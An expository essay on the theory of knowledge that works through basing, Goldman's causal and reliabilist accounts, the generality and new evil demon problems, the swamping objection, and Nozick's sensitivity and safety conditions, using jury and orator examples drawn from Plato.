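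Lehrer held that on Wednesday the lawyer knows his client is innocent. The lawyer has a conclusive argument, understands it, and can correctly answer anyone who asks how he knows. The logic of adequate reasons gives the same result for Wednesday if seeing that the proof works counts as accepting it, since the proof supports innocence, the lawyer accepts it, and it is adequate. But on that assumption the lawyer also accepted the proof on Tuesday, when he did not believe its conclusion. The logic rules this out, because by Reasons to beliefs anyone who accepts a reason believes what it supports.

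The case against Lehrer is that the lawyer had the proof on Tuesday and it didn't convince him. If the cards had come out the other way, he would have gone on thinking his client guilty with the same proof in front of him. He is right on Wednesday because of how somebody shuffled the cards. It would be different if the cards only removed his resistance to the proof, so that from then on the proof was enough to convince him. A good test is whether he would still believe in his client's innocence, because of the proof, if he lost his faith in tarot on Thursday. If so, his belief is now based on the proof, and he may well know. Lehrer has to say that the lawyer knows even if losing that faith would send him straight back to thinking his client guilty.

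A juror can be in the lawyer's position without consulting any cards. Suppose he hears two honest neighbours testify that they saw Callias with the stolen money. He understands that this is strong evidence, but it doesn't convince him. Then the prosecutor speaks beautifully about the victim's children, and the speech convinces the juror that Callias is guilty. When his wife later asks how he knows, he tells her about the neighbours. Everything he says is true and is a good reason to believe that Callias is guilty, but it isn't the reason he believes it.

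This lets Socrates explain the jurors' ignorance without relying on the claim that only an eyewitness can know. Jurors swayed by the oratory may have heard good evidence, but their verdict does not rest on it. More time in court would not help them unless it changed what persuaded them. The explanation does not cover jurors convinced by the neighbours.

### What connects a belief to a reason?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, causal theories hold that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes it in an appropriate way. On this view, the juror's belief is not based on the testimony, because the speech caused it and the testimony did not. Causal theories also allow for reasons that the believer is unaware of. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes a bar where subliminal messages cause customers to believe that it sells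 hot pretzels. It suggests that a customer who responds reliably to such messages might know about the pretzels, and know for a reason. Many readers will doubt this, because the customer could not say why he believes it, and a skilled orator may influence a jury in much the same way.

The words "in an appropriate way" are needed because a reason can cause a belief by the wrong route. Suppose the neighbours' testimony makes a juror so anxious about convicting Callias that he consults a soothsayer, who convinces him that Callias is guilty. The testimony caused his belief, since he would not have gone to the soothsayer without it, but the belief is based on the soothsayer's word. Philosophers call this a *deviant* causal chain. Such chains are easy to recognise but hard to define. A causal theorist who can only describe the right route as the one by which a belief comes to be based on a reason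 has not explained basing, because that description already relies on the idea.

According to *doxastic* theories, as Bondy (2017) explains in *Epistemic basing relation*, what matters is whether the reason seems to the believer to be a good one for her belief. The anxious juror's visit to the soothsayer is then no special problem, because how the belief came about is not decisive. These theories also suit Lehrer, since on Wednesday the lawyer does regard the proof as a good reason. But they suit the juror who was moved by the speech just as well, because he sincerely thinks that the testimony is good evidence. They therefore have difficulty with rationalisation, where people sincerely cite reasons that had nothing to do with why they believe. Another difficulty is that a small child who believes it is raining because she sees the rain may have no view about what counts as a good reason.

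Bondy mentions two other possibilities. One appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their belief. This is close to the idea in the *Theaetetus* that a person who knows must be able to give and receive a reason, but the rationalising juror would pass this test too, as his conversation with his wife shows. On the other, *dispositional* account, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise it or give it up on losing that reason. This fits the Thursday test for the lawyer. It also implies that the rationalising juror's belief does not rest on the neighbours' testimony, since he would stay convinced even if they withdrew it.

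Mixed reasons are a problem for the dispositional account. A juror who is independently convinced by two honest witnesses might keep his belief if either one recanted. The account then seems to imply that neither witness's testimony is his reason, although both plainly are. A defender can reply that the juror's confidence would drop if one witness recanted, or that he would give up the belief if both did.

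Some philosophers combine the approaches. Ru Ye's theory has both a causal and a doxastic part. It appears in a Routledge collection edited by Bondy and J. Adam Carter, which also includes Hamid Vahid's chapter on dispositions and two experiments by Turri on how basing figures in common-sense thinking about knowledge. Requiring both a cause and the believer's endorsement handles the jury cases fairly well. It excludes the rationalising juror, who endorses the testimony but was not moved by it, and the pretzel customer, who was moved by a message he never had the chance to endorse. But it still excludes the small child, and it leaves open which causal routes are the right ones.

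### Using a good reason badly

A belief may not be well founded even if it rests on a good reason. On what Turri calls the orthodox view, a person justifiedly holds a belief if she has good reasons for it and bases it on them. He argues that this view is false because it leaves out how she uses those reasons. Suppose a juror convicts Callias solely on the neighbours' honest testimony, but infers the verdict from it using his own rule that any two statements made in court prove whatever the prosecutor says next. The testimony is an excellent reason, and he bases his belief on it, but he would have reached the same verdict from two irrelevant statements.

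People do not usually treat their rules of inference as further evidence, so it is hard to repair the account by counting the rule as one of his reasons, and a bad one. If people had to reason that way, they would need another rule to get from the evidence and the first rule to the conclusion, then another rule for that step, and so on. At some point a person has to reason well without adding another rule to the evidence.

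Turri proposes that a person has justification to believe something because she is able to form a justified belief in it. He concludes that philosophers usually get the order of explanation wrong, because they start with having justification and then add that the belief is based on it to get justified belief. On this view, the juror with the strange rule would have justification for his verdict only if he were also able to reach it properly.

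Critics object that people can have justification for beliefs they are unable to form in the right way. Lehrer's lawyer on Tuesday looks like an example. He has the proof and understands it, and it is natural to say that he ought to believe his client is innocent, but his feelings prevent him from basing that belief on the proof. Turri could answer that the lawyer still has the ability and that emotion only stops him from using it, just as a pianist still knows how to play when the piano is locked.

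## Is a reliable way of forming beliefs enough?

Reliability is not enough by itself, because a way of forming beliefs can be reliable just because nearly everything people use it on happens to be true. Reliability still explains a good deal about why some beliefs are better than others. The idea grew out of the American philosopher Alvin Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967), which starts from the simpler thought that a person knows a fact only if the fact is connected with what caused her belief.

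### The fact must help cause the belief

Smith's either-or statement is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but that fact had nothing to do with why Smith believed it. If Smith had believed it because of a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he would have known it. Goldman concluded that a person knows that p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with her believing that p. His list of appropriate ways, which he left open, includes perception, memory, and causal chains that the person correctly reconstructs by well-supported inferences.

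This theory distinguishes the eyewitness to Plato's robbery from the orator's jury. Callias took the money, and that caused the eyewitness to believe that he took it. The orator would have made the same speech whoever had taken it. On this theory, jurors who rely on an honest neighbour can also know who took the money, even though they did not see the crime. The theft caused the neighbour's belief, and her belief caused her testimony. From her testimony, the jurors infer that she believes Callias took the money, and then that he did.

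A causal connection alone may not exclude the orator's jurors. If Callias had robbed nobody, there might have been no trial and no speech, so his act may be among the causes of their belief. Goldman therefore also needs his requirement that a knower correctly reconstruct the causal chain. He illustrates it with a reporter who sees something happen and reports it correctly, but whose newspaper accidentally prints the opposite. A reader overlooks the word "not" and so believes the truth. The event is a cause of his belief, but he is wrong about how the one led to the other, so he does not know that the event happened. The jurors are in a similar position if they think the orator accuses Callias because he has found out the truth, when he does it for the fee.

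The fact does not have to cause the belief, as long as the two share a cause. Suppose a man tells someone on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, and he goes. His trip cannot have caused the listener's belief on Sunday that he would go, but his intention caused both. If he had changed his mind and kidnappers had then forced him to go downtown, the listener would still have been right, but only by accident.

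### Mathematics and general truths

The causal theory covers only empirical facts, which people learn through experience. Mattey, in *Causal Accounts of Knowledge*, notes that causal accounts apply most obviously to physical objects, because these act on the body. The boy in the *Meno* worked out a geometrical fact, which does not act on anything and so cannot have caused his belief.

Goldman left mathematics out on purpose because he thought justified true belief was an adequate definition of knowledge there. That is doubtful. Suppose a trustworthy teacher copies an answer from a table with a misprint in it, but accidentally writes down the right number. His pupil has good reason to believe the answer, but her belief is true only by luck, as Smith's was.

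General truths are a problem even among the kinds of knowledge the theory is meant to cover. People believe that everyone is mortal because they have seen or heard of many deaths, but the deaths of people not yet born have not caused any beliefs. Goldman deals with this by stipulating that if a fact causes a belief, any fact logically related to it also counts as a cause of that belief. The fact that everyone is mortal is logically related to the deaths of John, George and Oscar, which did cause the belief.

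This stretches the word "cause" a long way. Suppose a juror knows from the neighbours that Callias took the money. The juror also has good but misleading evidence that Callias's brother helped, and by coincidence the brother did help. The fact that both men did it is logically related to the fact that Callias did, so by the stipulation it is a cause of the juror's belief that both men did it. Only the requirement of correct reconstruction prevents this belief from being knowledge, so the theory relies less on causation than its name suggests.

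The theory also implies that the driver among the fake barns knows he is looking at a barn, since a real barn caused his belief. In 1976 Goldman responded by requiring that, to know this, the driver be able to tell the real barn from the fakes nearby.

### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) turned from the cause of a particular belief to the general kind of process that produced it. He wanted to say what makes a belief justified without using words such as "evidence" or "good reason", which also need explaining. Wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, whereas perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning its tendency to produce true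 beliefs. For example, somebody who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing he saw one than somebody who glimpsed it from far away.

A belief can be certain to be true and still be unjustified. In one of Goldman's examples, a dubious logician, Elmer Fraud, teaches Humperdink that any either-or statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink applies the rule to a forty-part statement whose seventh part is "I exist". He cannot believe this statement falsely, since he has to exist to believe it, but he has not noticed that. His belief is unjustified because he reached it through Fraud's rule.

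Reasoning needs separate treatment, since even perfect reasoning leads to false conclusions from false premises. A process is *conditionally reliable* if enough of its output beliefs are true when its input beliefs are true. The basic theory then has three clauses:

1. If a belief results immediately from a reliable process that does not take beliefs as input, it is justified.
2. If a belief results immediately from a process that takes beliefs as input and is at least conditionally reliable, and the input beliefs are themselves justified, it is justified.
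3. No other beliefs are justified.

Under the first clause, a juror who hears the neighbour speak has a justified belief about what she said. If he reasons well from this to Callias's guilt, his verdict is also justified, under the second clause. The juror who thinks that any two statements prove whatever the prosecutor says next fails the second clause, because his rule often leads from truths to falsehoods.

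Small risks of error add up when people reason in several steps. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of preserving the truth, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%, yet the conclusion can still count as justified under Goldman's clauses. Goldman admits this and replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing the problem.

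Goldman added a further condition to handle the case of Jones, who accurately remembers being seven. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that the memories are fake. He goes on believing his memories anyway. They come from a reliable process, but it seems unreasonable of him to ignore his parents. Goldman therefore proposed that a reliably produced belief is justified if the believer had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led him not to hold the belief if he had used it as well. Jones had one, since he could have taken account of what his parents said. Available processes include recalling evidence and thinking through what it implies, but not gathering more.

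The condition gives the wrong result when one piece of evidence cancels another. Suppose Jones's parents later confess that they made the story up. He could still use the process of trusting their first statement, and using it alone would still make him give up his memories, but he is now entitled to keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) reports that Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor have both objected to the condition on these grounds.

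Goldman meant this as a theory of justification, and he accepted that a justified true belief might still not be knowledge, for the kind of reason Gettier identified. For example, Mary's eyesight is reliable at fifteen feet even on the evening when she mistakes her brother-in-law for her husband.

### An orator and a witness

A constructed example shows a different weakness. Of 100 defendants, 80 are guilty. An orator prosecutes them all and persuades the jury in 95% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or not. His juries convict 76 of the guilty and 19 of the innocent, so they are right in 76 of the 95 cases where they believe the defendant is guilty, or 80%.

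If the juries instead ignore him and rely on a witness who accuses 95% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent, she accuses 76 guilty defendants and one innocent one. Juries that believe her are then right in 76 of 77 cases, or about 99%.

So far, reliability gives the right answer. But the results depend on how many of the defendants are guilty:

| Guilty defendants, out of 100 | Beliefs in guilt that are true: orator | Beliefs in guilt that are true: witness |
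|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% |
| 80 | 80% | 99% |
| 98 | 98% | 99.9% |

When 98 of the defendants are guilty, the orator's juries are right 98% of the time, although his speech carries no information about who is guilty. A juror who convicted everybody without listening would be right just as often. When only 10 are guilty, the witness's juries are right just 68% of the time, although her ability to tell the guilty from the innocent has not changed.

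The figures for true beliefs depend both on how common guilt is among the defendants and on how many times more often the jury comes to believe in guilt when the defendant is guilty than when the defendant is innocent. This ratio is 95% divided by 5%, or 19, for the witness, and 95% divided by 95%, or 1, for the orator. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the trial by the ratio gives the odds afterwards. If 80 in 100 defendants are guilty, the odds start at 4 to 1. The witness's accusation raises them to 76 to 1, while the orator's speech leaves them at 4 to 1.

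So a process can produce a high share of true beliefs without being responsive to the truth, and Goldman's definition measures the share. He deliberately left open whether reliability depends only on what actually happens or also on what would happen in other realistic circumstances. Counting other circumstances helps if the 98 guilty defendants are a fluke, but not if the court always has such a high share of guilty defendants because officials drop every doubtful case. Goldman's condition about other available processes does not help much either. If the jurors had considered the evidence as well as the speech, they would usually still have believed the defendant was guilty, because the evidence would usually have supported that.

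### Which process?

A reliabilist might reply that "believing this orator" is the wrong description of what the jurors did. A juror who comes to believe that Callias is guilty has heard a speech, heard a trial, and trusted a skilled pleader, and any of these could describe how he formed his belief. Suppose that people who hear a trial are right 85% of the time, but those who trust skilled pleaders are right only half the time. The same juror may then be justified on one description and unjustified on the other.

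Goldman saw this difficulty, now called the *generality problem*, and noted that a type narrow enough to have only one instance would be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set three requirements for a solution in 1998: it must choose the type on principle, the type's reliability must match how justified the belief seems, and the solution must remain true to the spirit of reliabilism. They doubted that any solution could meet all three.

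Some replies draw on psychology. Lyons takes the relevant type to be the procedure the mind used to handle the information, together with the conditions that affect how well it works, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. This suits the jury case, since a juror who responds to a fluent voice and one who weighs the neighbours' testimony are probably using different procedures. James Beebe adds that the type should be narrowed by dividing it for as long as the division makes a difference to how often the beliefs are true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this rule either fails to pick out one type or makes reliability the same as truth. The second could happen if the rule led to a type such as "being persuaded by a speech when the defendant is guilty", which never produces a false verdict of guilty.

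Others look at how people ordinarily describe belief formation. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants largely agreed on which verbs to use, and that their estimates of reliability went together with their judgements about whether the characters were justified. This is encouraging, but it may help least in a case like Plato's, because somebody who says that the jurors "were talked into it" has already judged their belief to be poor.

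Juan Comesaña replies that everybody has this problem. Anyone who thinks a justified belief must be based on good evidence has to explain what basing is, and he argues that this raises much the same question about which description matters. Because basing is hard to define, his reply is a fair answer to reliabilism's rivals, but it does not settle whether the juror is justified.

Reliabilists also disagree about where the belief-forming process begins. Goldman counted only what happens inside the believer's nervous system. On that view, a jury's belief is equally justified whether the witness is honest or a convincing liar. Sanford Goldberg argues that the witness's reliability should count as well. On his view, if she formed her belief a little too carelessly for it to be justified, her hearer's belief is not justified either, however carefully he listened.

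### The clairvoyant

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence either way about whether such powers exist or whether he has one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. The process is reliable, so by the first clause his belief is justified. BonJour thinks it plainly isn't, because from Norman's point of view the belief is no better than a hunch.

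Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they regard as reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by which list its process seems to belong on. Clairvoyance resembles processes that most people list as unreliable. This may well explain why readers agree with BonJour, but it leaves open whether they are right to agree with him.

Lyons accepts BonJour's verdict that Norman's belief is unjustified, and adds a condition to reliabilism. A belief that does not come from inference is justified only if it comes from a system that, like eyesight, developed through a combination of learning and inborn constraints. Readers tend to imagine that Norman's power appeared suddenly, in which case it does not meet this condition.

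Lyons's view is supported by an example that Goldman credits to Stewart Cohen and that Graham retells in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. The inhabitants of another possible world detect what is around them using clairvoyance waves, which are much like light or sound. It is hard to deny that their beliefs are justified. So Norman's problem may be that he lacks a normal history with his power, or any experience of its being right, and not that the power is clairvoyance.

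### The deceived twin

The Norman example is meant to show that reliability is not enough for justification. Another example, which Cohen and Keith Lehrer published in 1983, is meant to show that it is not even necessary. In Graham's version, Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Her twin Vicki has the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her, and nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Vicki responds to her experiences as sensibly as Norma does, yet reliabilism seems to imply that her beliefs are unjustified, because perception is unreliable for her.

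Philosophers call this the *new evil demon problem*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains, Descartes's demon raised the question of how we can tell that we are not being deceived. The new problem assumes the deception and concerns whether the victim's beliefs are justified.

Some reliabilists simply deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified, and say that they are rational or blameless instead. Others judge her perception by how it performs somewhere else. Graham argues against several versions of this:

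- If what matters is reliability in the actual world, then the beings who use clairvoyance waves are unjustified, because no such process works here.
- If what matters is reliability in worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one, justification depends on beliefs that may themselves be wild or contradictory. Goldman proposed this in 1986 and gave it up two years later.
- If what matters is reliability in surroundings that nobody has manipulated, people who switch on a lamp at night seem to lose their justification for what they see by it.

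Ernest Sosa lets the standard for justification depend on who is speaking, so that "actual" means the speaker's own world. Strangely, the clairvoyant beings can then truly call their beliefs justified, but it would be false for us to say the same about them.

*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* argues that our evidence includes public facts that a deceived person would lack but is not limited to what we know, so even radically deceived people can often have justified beliefs. None of this shows that Vicki *knows* anything about her surroundings, since almost all her beliefs about them are false. Someone could therefore agree that she is justified and still hold that knowledge requires reliability.

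### Does reliability add anything to a true belief?

Critics have also asked why reliability should matter once a belief is true. A true opinion about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the modern version of the problem:

1. Knowledge is reliably produced true belief.
2. If a belief is true, its having been reliably produced does not make it any more valuable.
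3. So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief that was unreliably produced.

This is called the *swamping* objection because the value of a belief's truth seems to swamp the value of its having been reliably formed. Zagzebski compares a true belief to a cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. The comparison works if truth is all that matters in inquiry, as taste may be all that matters in coffee.

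Goldman and Olsson grant that in one sense "know" may just mean "believe truly". If somebody asks how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we count everyone who has the information, wherever they got it. In that sense even the orator's jurors know that Callias is guilty. The objection concerns a stronger sense, in which knowledge is supposed to be worth more than true belief.

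Their main reply is that a person who has used a reliable process is more likely to form true beliefs in the future. Suppose two drivers on the way to Larissa reach a fork, and each has a navigation system that correctly tells her to turn right. The first system is right 95% of the time, and the second, which was lucky here, is right half the time. If two more forks lie ahead, the first driver has about a 90% chance of getting correct directions at both, and the second has a 25% chance. The reply assumes that similar problems normally come up again, the same method is normally still available, people normally reuse methods that have worked, and reliable methods normally stay reliable.

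Isaac Levi objected that people do not now care whether their later inquiries reach the truth. Olsson's *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009) answers with the example of a traveller whose guide has just made a lucky guess at the first of three junctions. If a friend warned the traveller that it was a guess, he would surely hesitate to follow the guide further.

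This reply is convincing about the guide, but it makes the value of knowledge look like the value of having a good guide. A driver with a reliable navigation system might guess correctly at the first fork while the system is restarting. She is just as likely to take the right road at the next two forks as if she had known the way at the first. The reply also gives little reason to value a juror's knowledge of who robbed whom if he will never sit on a jury or hear that witness again. Goldman and Olsson accept such exceptions and claim only that knowledge is normally worth more than true belief alone.

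They also offer a psychological explanation, which Goldman prefers. People value good motives at first because these tend to lead to good actions, but come to value them for their own sake, so that a kind act seems better when done from kindness than when done for show. People may have come to value reliable processes in the same way. This would explain why they rank knowledge above true belief, but it would not show that they are right to do so.

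Olsson (2007) offers another proposal, closer to Plato, in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*. He argues that reliably acquired beliefs are more likely to last, which matters whenever a person has to act on a belief over a long period. Goldberg, in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, appeals instead to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, which concern what would be true in other possible circumstances. The beliefs of the witness's jury and the orator's jury differ in this way even when both are right about Callias. If Callias had been innocent, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the orator would probably have persuaded the jury anyway.

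## Could the belief easily have been false?

Several philosophers base accounts of knowledge on the kind of difference between the orator's jury and the witness's. They ask what the person would have believed if the facts had been different, rather than how often a method produces true beliefs. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. It is *safe* if it could not easily have been false, given how she formed it. The two conditions sound alike but give different results in many cases, and each is unmet in some cases in which people seem to know.

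### Papier-mâché barns

Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, pointing out a cow, a tractor, a silo and a barn as they come into view. He has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and the barn is real. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. If he had looked at one of those, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman (1976) observed in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* that most people will say Henry knows he is looking at a barn until they hear about the facades, and will then want to take it back.

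Goldman argues that knowing something involves telling it apart from other things, as in "he doesn't know right from left". To know that he sees a barn, Henry must be able to distinguish his actual situation from any *relevant* situation in which the thing he sees isn't a barn. The facades make it relevant that he could be looking at a facade.

Henry could know that he sees a barn even if he would sometimes mistake other things for barns. In another of Goldman's examples, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and he would have taken a wolf for a dog, but he surely knows that the dachshund is one. Goldman therefore counts a possible mistake against knowledge only if the person would form the same belief, falsely, from the same appearance or one that differs only in ways that don't matter to the belief. This excludes the wolves, which look nothing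 like a dachshund, but includes the facades, which look just like barns.

The requirement that a belief could not easily have been false applies to an eyewitness who sees a theft while the thief's identical twin stands nearby. She may know which twin took the money if she can tell them apart, even without knowing how. If she would have mistaken either twin for the other, she doesn't know, even though she was looking at the right one.

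Goldman did not settle which situations are relevant. He asked whether it would matter if the only facades were in Sweden, and he was drawn to the view that the word "know" has no fixed rule for such cases. His condition is therefore least helpful in the cases people disagree about.

Fred Dretske had proposed a similar condition in 1971, that a person knows something only if she has a conclusive reason for it. The Information Philosopher's *Fred Dretske* quotes his test for whether a reason R is conclusive for a fact P: "R would not be the case unless P were the case". Goldman objected that Dretske held too much of the actual situation fixed, such as the distance and the lighting, when asking what would have happened if P were false.

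### Tracking the truth

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a shortened reprint from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, tried to do without a separate idea of relevance. On his first version, four conditions are together necessary and sufficient for a person S to have knowledge of p:

1. p is true.
2. Bp, which is short for "S believes p".
3. ¬p □→ ¬Bp. If p were false, S would not believe it.
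4. p □→ Bp. If p were true, S would believe it.

The boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". It is weaker than logical entailment, because it concerns only the possible worlds most like the actual one. Condition 3, now known as sensitivity, can therefore hold even if there are remote worlds in which p is false and S believes it anyway.

Nozick meant condition 4 to cover other situations close to the actual one, so S can fail it even though p is true and S believes it. In an example he takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report that a dictator has been killed, and later editions falsely deny it. Everyone who hears the denial believes it or stops being sure. One man happens not to hear it and goes on believing the truth. He fails condition 4 because he would have given up his belief if he had heard the denial.

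Nozick refined his account further to handle the case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would still have believed it. Yet she surely knows that he is well. Nozick's revised third condition, which Barrington quotes in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, concerns what she would have believed if her grandson had been ill and she had used the same method. Her method was looking at him, and if she had looked at him when he was ill, she would have seen that he was. Nozick changed condition 4 in the same way.

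Barrington replies that this brings back the problem of saying which method somebody used. If the grandmother's method was "looking at her grandson", we can suppose that on a day when he was ill he would have sat reading and she would have thought him well. If it was "watching him race around", she can use it only when he is racing around, so she could never have learned from it that he was ill.

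Mentioning a method helps in the jury case, though. Without the robbery there might have been no trial and no belief in Callias's guilt, which would make even the belief of the orator's jury sensitive. Under the revised condition, what matters is what the jurors would have believed if Callias had been innocent and they had still relied on the orator. They would have believed him guilty, so they don't know. The eyewitness passes, because if Callias had not taken the money she would not have seen him take it. So do jurors who rely on a neighbour who saw the robbery and would not have accused an innocent man, although Socrates denies that such jurors know.

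The belief of the man looking at the stopped clock is not sensitive, since he would have believed the same thing ten minutes later, when it would have been false. Henry is harder to classify. Nozick assumes that if there had been no barn on that spot, there might have been a facade. But if there would have been only grass, Henry's belief is sensitive, however many facades line the rest of the road.

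### Not knowing what follows

The best-known objection to Nozick's theory is that it breaks *closure*, the principle that if a person knows one thing and believes another because it follows from the first, she knows the second as well. Nozick believes that he is sitting in a chair in Jerusalem. If he weren't, he would be standing up or somewhere nearby, and would notice, so on the theory he knows that he is sitting there. If he is sitting there, then he is not floating in a tank near another star while scientists feed him the experience of sitting in Jerusalem. But if he were in the tank, he would still believe that he wasn't, so on the theory he doesn't know that he isn't.

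Nozick welcomed this result because it let him agree with the sceptic that nobody can rule out being in the tank, without agreeing that nobody knows where they are sitting. In Dretske's more everyday example, a visitor to the zoo can know that the animal in front of her is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule painted to look like one, but she has done nothing to check for paint.

The drawback is that people must be able to say "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat", which sounds absurd. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, a 2026 survey, suggests that it sounds absurd mainly because the speaker is talking about himself. Suppose a couple read a train timetable, and while the wife is buying coffee, her husband confirms that it hasn't changed. He can naturally say that she knows when the train leaves but doesn't know that the timetable hasn't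 changed. This example weakens the objection based on how the first sentence sounds, but it isn't a counterexample to closure, because the wife hasn't inferred anything about changes to the timetable.

Nozick also had trouble keeping the failure of closure under control. Let h be "I have hands" and v be "I am a handless brain in a vat". Alspector-Kelly sets out this derivation:

1. Suppose that I know h.
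2. Then I can come to know h ∨ ¬v, since an either-or statement follows from either of its halves.
3. But h entails ¬v, so h ∨ ¬v is true in exactly the same circumstances as ¬v.
4. So I can come to know ¬v, that I am not a brain in a vat.

Nozick accepted the principle behind step 2 and the principle that knowledge carries over between equivalent statements. Together they imply that people have knowledge he says nobody has, so he has to drop one of them.

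Saul Kripke made the failure of closure look worse. Suppose that nobody can build a *red* facade in Henry's district, and that Henry, who doesn't know this, is looking at a real red barn. His belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, because if it weren't one, it wouldn't look like one. His belief that it is a barn isn't sensitive, because a white facade might have been there instead and would have fooled him. So on Nozick's first version, Henry knows that he sees a red barn but not that he sees a barn. This is much harder to accept than not knowing about tanks and vats. In a debate with Dretske that includes Dretske's *The Case against Closure*, John Hawthorne argued more generally that anyone who gives up closure also has to give up the principle that a person who knows "P and Q" can come to know P.

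Defenders of Nozick reply that Henry infers "it's a barn" from "it's a red barn", and that he could not have done this with a white facade. If the inference is part of his method, both beliefs are sensitive. But then the barn's colour gives Henry knowledge that it's a barn, although he has no idea that the colour matters. If he seemed to lack knowledge among ordinary facades, he seems to lack it here too. The reply therefore preserves closure by counting both beliefs as knowledge, when neither seems to be.

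### Safety

Ernest Sosa proposed replacing Nozick's third condition, ¬p □→ ¬Bp, with its contrapositive, Bp □→ p, which says that if S were to believe that p, p would be true. With an ordinary "if … then", the two would be equivalent. With the boxed arrow they are not, as an example from David Lewis shows. Suppose Boris stayed home from a party only to avoid Olga, who would have gone whether or not he did. Then it is true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga hadn't gone, Boris still wouldn't have, since he would gladly have gone without her.

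The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* distinguishes three leading versions:

- Sosa requires p to be true in every close world where the person believes p in the same way.
- Timothy Williamson requires that a person who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. This covers similar beliefs formed in similar ways, as well as the belief in question.
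- Pritchard requires the belief to be true in most nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way, and in all of the very closest ones.

Williamson adds that we can't decide which cases are similar without already having some view about who knows what. He therefore offers safety as a description of how knowledge works, not as a test we could apply without already having such a view.

Henry fails the safety condition even if there would have been only grass in that spot without his barn, provided he could easily have looked at a facade further along the road and taken it for a barn. The man with the stopped clock also fails, since he could easily have looked a few minutes earlier and formed a false belief about the time.

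More of our everyday beliefs about what we can't see can count as knowledge if knowledge requires safety rather than sensitivity. In Sosa's example, a man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. If it had snagged, he would still have believed this, so his belief is insensitive. But if the chute is in good order, the bag could not easily have snagged, so the belief is safe. The same goes for his belief that he isn't a brain in a vat. If he were one, he would still believe that he wasn't, but worlds like that are very unlike ours. On the safety condition, he can therefore know both that he has hands and that he is not a handless brain.

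Some philosophers think safety is too easy to satisfy. Zalabardo (2016) holds that certain beliefs that are not knowledge are safe but not sensitive. Alspector-Kelly points out that if no close world contains brains in vats, the belief that one isn't a brain in a vat is safe however one formed it. A man who believes this because his astrologer told him so has a safe belief, but it would be strange to say that he knows it.

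A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. A woman takes her temperature with a faulty thermometer, which happens to give the right reading of 38°C. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, but it is not safe, because in other close worlds nobody distracts her and she forms a false belief from the thermometer's reading.

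### The lottery ticket

Most people agree that the owner of a lottery ticket doesn't know, before the draw, that it will lose, even at odds of ten million to one. Sensitivity explains this easily, because she would still have believed it would lose if it had been going to win. Safety can explain it only if the ticket could easily win. Arguably it could, since a win would only require a few balls to fall differently.

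But if one close world where she wins is enough to make the ticket holder's belief unsafe, one where the bag snags should make the man's belief about his rubbish unsafe too. John Greco put this as a dilemma, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes. If safety requires truth in *most* close worlds, the ticket holder knows that she will lose. If it requires truth in *all* of them, the man at the chute may not know where his rubbish is. Pritchard answers that the man does know, unless the bag could easily have snagged in the chute.

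That is a reasonable answer about the chute, but it doesn't fit Alspector-Kelly's version of the lottery. In his version, a ball that the ticket's owner needs is stuck in the machine, and only a violent shake could free it. Her ticket could no longer easily win, though she has no idea of this. She still doesn't seem to know that it will lose. She lacks evidence about *her* ticket, and making a win a more remote possibility doesn't give her any.

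### Who else could have hired the speaker?

The versions of safety differ on the orator's jury. If Callias is guilty and had planned the robbery for months, there may be no close world in which he is innocent, and so none in which the jury wrongly believes him guilty. If so, the jurors' belief is safe on Sosa's version, even though they would have believed anything the orator told them.

Williamson's version avoids this because it also covers other beliefs the jurors might have formed in the same way. If Callias could easily have found the better speech-writer, the jurors could easily have believed, falsely, that he was innocent, so their actual belief is unsafe.

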